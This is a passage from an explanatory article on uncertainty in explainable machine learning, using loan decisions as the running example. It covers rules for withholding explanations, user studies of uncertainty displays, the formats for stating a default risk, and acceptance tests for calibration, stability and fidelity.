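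Zhu and colleagues tested this on ten small datasets of 150 to 596 cases each, and on images of handwritten digits. For the small datasets, the black-box model predicted each case's label from its seven nearest neighbours. The counterfactual was the nearest training case whose label differed from the prediction. They measured the instability of SHAP values with Alvarez-Melis's ratio, using 30 variations close to each case.

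The table shows the rank correlations, averaged over the ten datasets, for three of the methods they used to estimate aleatoric uncertainty. If the rule holds, the numbers should be negative in the second column and positive in the other two.

| Aleatoric estimate | With distance to the counterfactual | With instability of SHAP, all cases | With instability of SHAP, without the 30% highest in epistemic uncertainty |
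|---|---|---|---|
| From the seven nearest neighbours | −0.69 | 0.21 | 0.43 |
| From distances to the centre of each class | −0.40 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| Entropy split of a random forest | −0.18 | 0.32 | 0.27 |

All the averages have the predicted sign, but the strongest result follows partly from the experiment's design. If three of the seven neighbours have the other label, the aleatoric estimate is high and the counterfactual must be one of those three. If all seven have the predicted label, the estimate is low and the counterfactual must be farther away than any of them. The random forest doesn't use these neighbours, and its correlation is much weaker. On two datasets, glass and ionosphere, its correlation has the wrong sign, at 0.15 and 0.30. Zhu and colleagues count both as statistically significant, but they tested for a correlation in either direction.

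Rejecting the cases with the highest epistemic uncertainty clearly helped the nearest-neighbour estimate. On a wine dataset, that estimate's correlation with the instability of SHAP rose from −0.31 to 0.52. With the random forest, rejection lowered the correlation on five datasets and raised it on four. So the benefit of rejection depends on the choice of estimates.

A short distance also doesn't ensure that the counterfactual is valid, because the procedure checks a training case's recorded label, not the model's prediction for it. Where the classes are mixed, the nearest borrower who repaid may be surrounded by people who defaulted, and the model may predict default for him too. Showing him to the applicant would then not tell her how to get a different decision. This problem is most likely when aleatoric uncertainty is high, which is when the rule recommends counterfactuals. As with LUX,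 someone should run the model on the counterfactual before presenting it.

The paper doesn't set a fixed threshold for withholding an explanation. It uses the 30% cut only in the SHAP analysis, and otherwise shows how the number of rejected explanations changes with the threshold. Its only evidence that rejected explanations are poor is one example from the glass data and one image of a digit. A bank would have to choose both thresholds itself, preferably by checking how reliable the explanations are on held-out cases above and below each one.

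### Where the rule can fail

How well the rule works depends on how well the two estimates separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. Suppose a bank withholds explanations from the 30% of applicants with the highest epistemic estimates. It gives a counterfactual to any remaining applicant whose aleatoric estimate is in the top 30% overall. If the estimates are independent, 21% of all applicants get a counterfactual. If both rank the applicants in the same order, nobody does, because the 30% with the highest aleatoric estimates are the same applicants who get no explanation.

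A biased model causes a different problem, because its bias can look like aleatoric uncertainty, as with the first factory's straight line. The rule would then give a useless counterfactual for a warm machine, since the line predicts the same chance of failure at every temperature.

Even if the estimates are good, withholding explanations may deny them to the people who need them most. The model's epistemic uncertainty is more likely to be high for a loan applicant with an unusual history, and the bank's decision affects her as much as it affects any other applicant. If the bank refuses her loan and gives no reason, she can't find out whether it used the wrong figure for her debts.

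Zhu and colleagues don't discuss this objection directly. Their nearest reply is that high epistemic uncertainty is itself an explanation, namely that the model made this prediction because it lacks training. That is useful to the bank, which can collect more data, but it doesn't tell the applicant which features led to her refusal. High epistemic uncertainty also doesn't necessarily make the ordinary explanation wrong. SHAP values can accurately describe what a model did with an unfamiliar input, even when nobody should rely on the prediction.

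The explanation they recommend withholding can be worth keeping, because it can show which features make a case unusual. In their own example, SHAP ranked barium content and refractive index as the two most important features for the most epistemically uncertain case in the glass data. When the researchers plotted the training data on those two features, the case was clearly an outlier.

It seems better to withhold the automatic decision than the explanation. The bank can refer the applicant to a loan officer, who sees the ordinary explanation with a warning and the features that make the applicant unlike those in the training data. CLUE's examples could also help, provided the officer sees several of them.

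The table below adapts the rule in this way. "High" and "low" are relative to thresholds that someone has checked on held-out data.

| What the estimates show | Explanation to give | Next action |
|---|---|---|
| Both kinds low | Feature importances or a rule, if they are stable | Use the prediction |
| Aleatoric high, epistemic low | The probability, and a counterfactual for which the model does give a different output | Accept or price the risk, or measure a new feature |
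| Epistemic high, aleatoric low | The unfamiliar features, with the ordinary explanation and a warning | Refer the case to a person, and collect records of similar cases |
| Both kinds high | The same, with a note that the aleatoric estimate may change | Refer the case, collect records, then estimate both again |
| Wide Venn-Abers interval | The interval, and the number of held-back cases behind it | Hold back more cases with similar scores |
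| Estimates that fail the separation checks | Total uncertainty, with the same type of explanation for everyone | Refer cases with high total uncertainty, and improve the estimates |

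## Showing the uncertainty to people and judging whether it helps

An uncertainty estimate is useful to a loan officer only if she understands it and makes better decisions because of it. Researchers have tested this much less often than they have proposed new estimates. (The worked numbers about loans and other invented cases below are our own calculations.)

### Where the uncertainty comes in

Förster, Hagn and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Uncertainties in Explainable AI*, name four sources of uncertainty in decisions that people make with the help of explanations: the data, the model, the explanation method and the human. For the applicant whom the bank refused, they might look like this:

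- Data: the bank may have recorded her debts wrongly.
- Model: it learned from few people with new jobs.
- Explanation method: LIME may give her debts a different importance on each run.
- Human: the loan officer may not know what the importance means, or how far to trust her own judgment.

This list groups uncertainty by where it arises, so it is compatible with the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. The term "model uncertainty" can still be confusing, because here it also covers sparse data and poor training, while Hüllermeier and Waegeman use it only for uncertainty about the family of models.

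Uncertainty from one source can affect the next. Förster and colleagues note that even a faithful explanation can't make up for a model that is unreliable far from its training data, so checking the explanation method alone isn't enough.

Förster and colleagues' literature search returned 923 papers, and they kept 92, including 40 that they found by following citations. Most of these papers study only one source of uncertainty. Four of the five search strings each targeted a single source, which may have favoured such papers, but the fifth was general. They also found little evidence on how uncertainty affects people's trust and decisions, whether or not the system shows it.

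The March 2026 survey by Löfström and colleagues is narrower, covering only methods that make uncertainty part of the explanation. They started with 184 papers and ended with 46, although their exclusion counts would leave 47. Most of the papers evaluated explanations by the model's accuracy or by stability. Few involved people, and those people were often experts who judged whether an explanation fitted what they already knew.

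By our count, 19 of the 46 papers in the survey's list studied both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, 13 studied only epistemic, four studied only aleatoric, and ten were unclear about which kind they studied. So the distinction is common in the methods, but there is little evidence on what readers do with it.

### How people use the uncertainty they see

*Show or Suppress?* (2021) asked people to act as wine inspectors. A system predicted each wine's quality from five chemical measurements, two of which were uncertain, and participants accepted the wine if they thought its score was above 50. Some versions of the system showed a feature attribution, with or without an error range for each feature. Others suppressed the uncertain features by shifting some of their importance to the other features.

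In interviews with 12 people from a university, most understood both approaches, but they used the error ranges differently. Some assumed the worst case and lowered their estimate of the wine's score. One person accepted borderline wines because the score could be above 50. Most didn't become less confident after seeing the ranges, and a few became more confident.

The system gave its total score an error of ±1.9. The ranges for the individual features only showed where that error came from, but one participant mistook them for additional uncertainty and widened his own estimate. A designer who adds error bars to feature importances should state whether the uncertainty of the prediction already includes them.

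The researchers then designed a larger online experiment, in which each participant used two versions of the system, with 15 wines per version. They chose only wines for which the system's score was on the correct side of 50, so someone who copied the system every time would have made no mistakes. This design can compare how quickly and confidently people work with each version, but it can't show whether seeing uncertainty helps them reject a wrong prediction.

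Other studies do compare predictions shown with and without uncertainty. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) describes one by Prabhudesai and co-workers, in which 17 lay people used an interactive chart, a system that gave predictions alone, and the same system with uncertainty added. A study this small can show how people reason, but not how much their decisions improve. The nurse-scheduling paper also reports an earlier finding that age and familiarity with statistics affected how well people made decisions with AI.

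People can also learn from a model's stated probabilities. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), novices looked at images of white blood cells and gave the probability that each was a blast cell. After each judgment, they saw the prediction of an AI that was about 94% accurate, shown as either a percentage or a category. The claim in the title could hold if learners consistently distort the probabilities they see, because errors in the AI's probabilities might then cancel out their own. Either way, a calibrated display doesn't guarantee calibrated users, so it is worth measuring the calibration of both.

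### Trust is a poor substitute for good decisions

In many studies, participants report how much they trust a system or how confident they feel. These answers can change while the quality of their decisions stays the same.

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) gave participants help with logic puzzles in stages. They first answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, and then saw an explanation. Their accuracy rose after the AI's answer and levelled off after the explanation, whereas their confidence rose only after the explanation. The explanation always came last, so part of the extra confidence may have come from having more time to think. Even so, researchers who measured only confidence would have concluded that the explanations helped.

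The experiment didn't test displays of uncertainty, and the evidence on those is mixed. *Uncertainty in XAI* reports that people trust a model more when they hear that it is accurate, and adjust their trust if it performs better or worse than stated. But in another study the review describes, explanations lowered trust when participants also saw the model's confidence in each prediction.

Lower trust isn't necessarily a bad result. The review distinguishes algorithm aversion, where people reject good advice, from blind trust, where they follow bad advice. A fall in average trust could mean that people are rejecting more good advice or following less bad advice, and a trust questionnaire can't show which.

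### Which kind of uncertainty should lower confidence more?

Löfström and colleagues leave open whether users should trust an explanation less when it has high epistemic uncertainty or high aleatoric uncertainty. Some evidence indicates what professionals would want to see in each case.

LaRocco, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *The Clinician's Veto*, surveyed 136 US clinicians about AI systems that prescribe drugs on their own and pass doubtful cases to a person. In one scenario, several treatments were reasonable and the evidence didn't clearly favour one (aleatoric uncertainty). In the other, the system had seen too few similar cases (epistemic uncertainty). The clinicians didn't see these terms. About 60% thought the two scenarios called for fundamentally different approaches, and the clinicians' preferred displays also differed between the scenarios.

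| What the system should show | Aleatoric scenario | Epistemic scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Competing options with confidence scores | 71.0% | 36.9% |
| The clinical data, with no recommendation | 15.3% | 46.9% |

The shift is large, but even in the epistemic scenario fewer than half of the clinicians wanted the system to withhold its recommendation. This is a reason to hesitate before adopting a rule that withholds output whenever epistemic uncertainty is high. The results are also only stated preferences, mostly from one university-associated hospital system. LaRocco and colleagues didn't measure whether either display improves prescriptions, and a clinician may prefer a list of options that makes her decisions worse.

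The answer to Löfström and colleagues' question seems to depend on what the reader can do. As with the bets on the two coins, an officer who can only approve or refuse needs the total uncertainty, while one who can ask for more information should pay more attention to epistemic uncertainty. Neither officer can tell from the aleatoric or epistemic uncertainty whether the explanation describes the model correctly.

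### Four ways to display one rule

Take the rule that the bank refuses applicants with debts above €8,000 and monthly income below €2,200. Suppose 20 past borrowers whose records the bank left out of the training data met these conditions, and 14 of them defaulted. The bank could report this in at least four ways.

| Form | What the officer reads | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Number | "70% chance of default" | It would look the same with 1,400 defaults among 2,000 borrowers |
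| Interval | "48% to 85%" | She may take it for the range of this applicant's possible outcomes |
| Words | "Likely to default" | One reader may think of 60% and another of 90% |
| Frequency | "14 of 20 similar borrowers defaulted" | "Similar" may mean only that they meet the same two conditions |

The interval in the table is a standard 95% confidence interval for the default rate among such borrowers. A Venn-Abers interval based on the same 20 people would run from 67% to 71%, since it measures only how far one more outcome could move the estimate. An officer who saw the Venn-Abers interval would conclude that the default rate is safely above the bank's limit of 50%, but the confidence interval includes that limit. Both calculations are correct, so an interval is of little use without a label identifying what it measures.

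A single number needs a label too. As with the rule certainty in LUX, 70% could be the share of borrowers who defaulted, the average of the model's probabilities, or the share of the model's decisions that the rule predicts correctly.

Verbal labels are easy to read, but they need cutoffs. If "high risk" starts at 70%, applicants at 69% and 70% get different labels, while applicants at 70% and 99% get the same one. Förster and colleagues note that numerical measures convey finer differences than categories such as low, medium and high.

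The frequency shows how much evidence there is, but it can mislead if the people counted aren't typical. The bank knows who defaulted only among the people it lent to. If it already refused most applicants with high debts and low incomes, the 20 who got loans were probably better risks than the rest, and the 70% would be too low for a typical applicant who meets the conditions.

Graphs can show more than any of these, but not everyone can read them. *Show or Suppress?* first tried violin plots, which draw the whole distribution as a shape that is wider where values are more likely. It switched to a table with ± numbers after many lay users in an online pilot struggled to learn to read the plots. Clinicians can also find measures of uncertainty difficult to interpret and use, according to *Explainability and uncertainty* (Salvi, Seoni and colleagues, 2025).

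For this rule, it is reasonable to combine two of the forms: "Of 20 past borrowers with debts above €8,000 and income below €2,200, 14 defaulted. The true rate for such borrowers could plausibly be anywhere from 48% to 85%." This is longer than "70%", but the officer can see what was counted and that the bank's limit lies inside the range. The bank would have to test whether it leads to better decisions.

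### Acceptance tests

Someone who has to approve such a system can test it in five ways. The first four need only data and the model, while the last needs users.

To test whether the stated certainty is calibrated, the tester first decides whether it refers to the borrower's outcome or to the model's decision. She then collects new cases for which the system states a certainty of about 90% and counts how often it is right. If it is right in only 140 of 200 cases (70%), the system is overconfident, since chance alone would rarely move the share more than about four points from 90%.

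The count should be separate for each group or site. Salvi and colleagues describe a pneumonia model that did well on internal tests but failed to generalize to other hospitals, partly because it had learned signs of where and how each X-ray was taken. Poor calibration may be worse than having no uncertainty estimate. Clinicians in LaRocco's survey rated the safety of two systems against one that never passes cases to a person, on a scale from 1 (much worse) to 5 (much better). The system with calibrated confidence averaged 3.71, and the one with uncalibrated confidence averaged 2.06.

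**Coverage of the intervals.** About 95 of every 100 intervals with a stated coverage of 95% should contain the true value. If only 80 do, the stated coverage is too high. Nobody can observe one applicant's true probability of default, so this test needs either artificial data with known probabilities or intervals for something observable, such as the amount repaid. An interval from 0 to 1 always contains the probability, so the tester should also check how wide the intervals are. Average coverage can hide failures for unusual applicants, so she should check their coverage separately.

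**Stability under reruns.** As with feature importances, the tester reruns the explainer on the same case with new random seeds. The result is bad if, for example, the explainer gives debts as the main reason for refusal in 30 of 50 runs and income in the other 20, because the reason the applicant receives then depends on the seed. Fixing the seed would only hide this instability. *Uncertainty in XAI* treats robustness to small changes in the input as a separate requirement that applies only where the model itself is robust.

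To test **fidelity to the black-box model**, the tester compares the explanation's predictions with the model's outputs on new cases near the original. An unfaithful explanation can still look sensible. Salvi and colleagues mention a skin-cancer model that was more likely to call a lesion malignant if the photograph included a ruler, because rulers were more common in its training images of malignant lesions. An explanation that highlighted only the lesion would seem right to a dermatologist but hide the model's reliance on the ruler.

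The measure of fidelity also matters. *Show or Suppress?* adds noise to the input and measures how far the explanation's prediction then lies from the model's output for the original input:

$$E_\epsilon\big[(f(x) - g(x+\epsilon))^2\big],$$

where $f$ is the model, $g$ the explanation and $\epsilon$ the noise. Suppose the model's output is twice the alcohol reading, the reading is 1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5. An explanation that gives alcohol its true weight of 2 has an expected squared distance of 1. One that ignores alcohol and always predicts 2 has a distance of 0, a perfect score. The measure is useful for finding explanations that don't react to noise, but it can reward an explanation for hiding a feature that the model uses. It therefore can't replace the ordinary comparison, in which the model and the explanation receive the same input.

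**Better decisions by users.** *Uncertainty in XAI* suggests that researchers favour measures such as fidelity and stability because they are easy to compute, although usefulness to people may matter most. To test usefulness, the bank can randomly assign loan officers to see the prediction and explanation with or without the uncertainty. The test cases must include some that the model gets wrong, and the bank must know the right answer for every case.

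The bank should report the results separately for correct and incorrect predictions. Suppose officers follow 90% of the correct predictions and 60% of the incorrect ones without the display, and 80% and 30% with it.

| Share of predictions that are correct | Right decisions without the display | Right decisions with the display |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 78% |
| 60% | 70% | 76% |

The display halves the number of wrong predictions that officers follow, but it improves their decisions only when the model is wrong fairly often. With the more accurate model, the display makes them reject too much good advice. If a missed default costs more than a lost customer, the bank should compare total costs instead of counting correct decisions.

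Detecting a rise from 70% to 76% with 80% probability takes roughly 860 independent decisions in each group, and more if each officer makes many of them. The test should also run long enough that the display is no longer new to the officers, because most existing studies measure only short-term effects, according to Förster and colleagues. A system fails this test if officers with the display decide no better than those without it, even if they say they trust the system more or understand it better.
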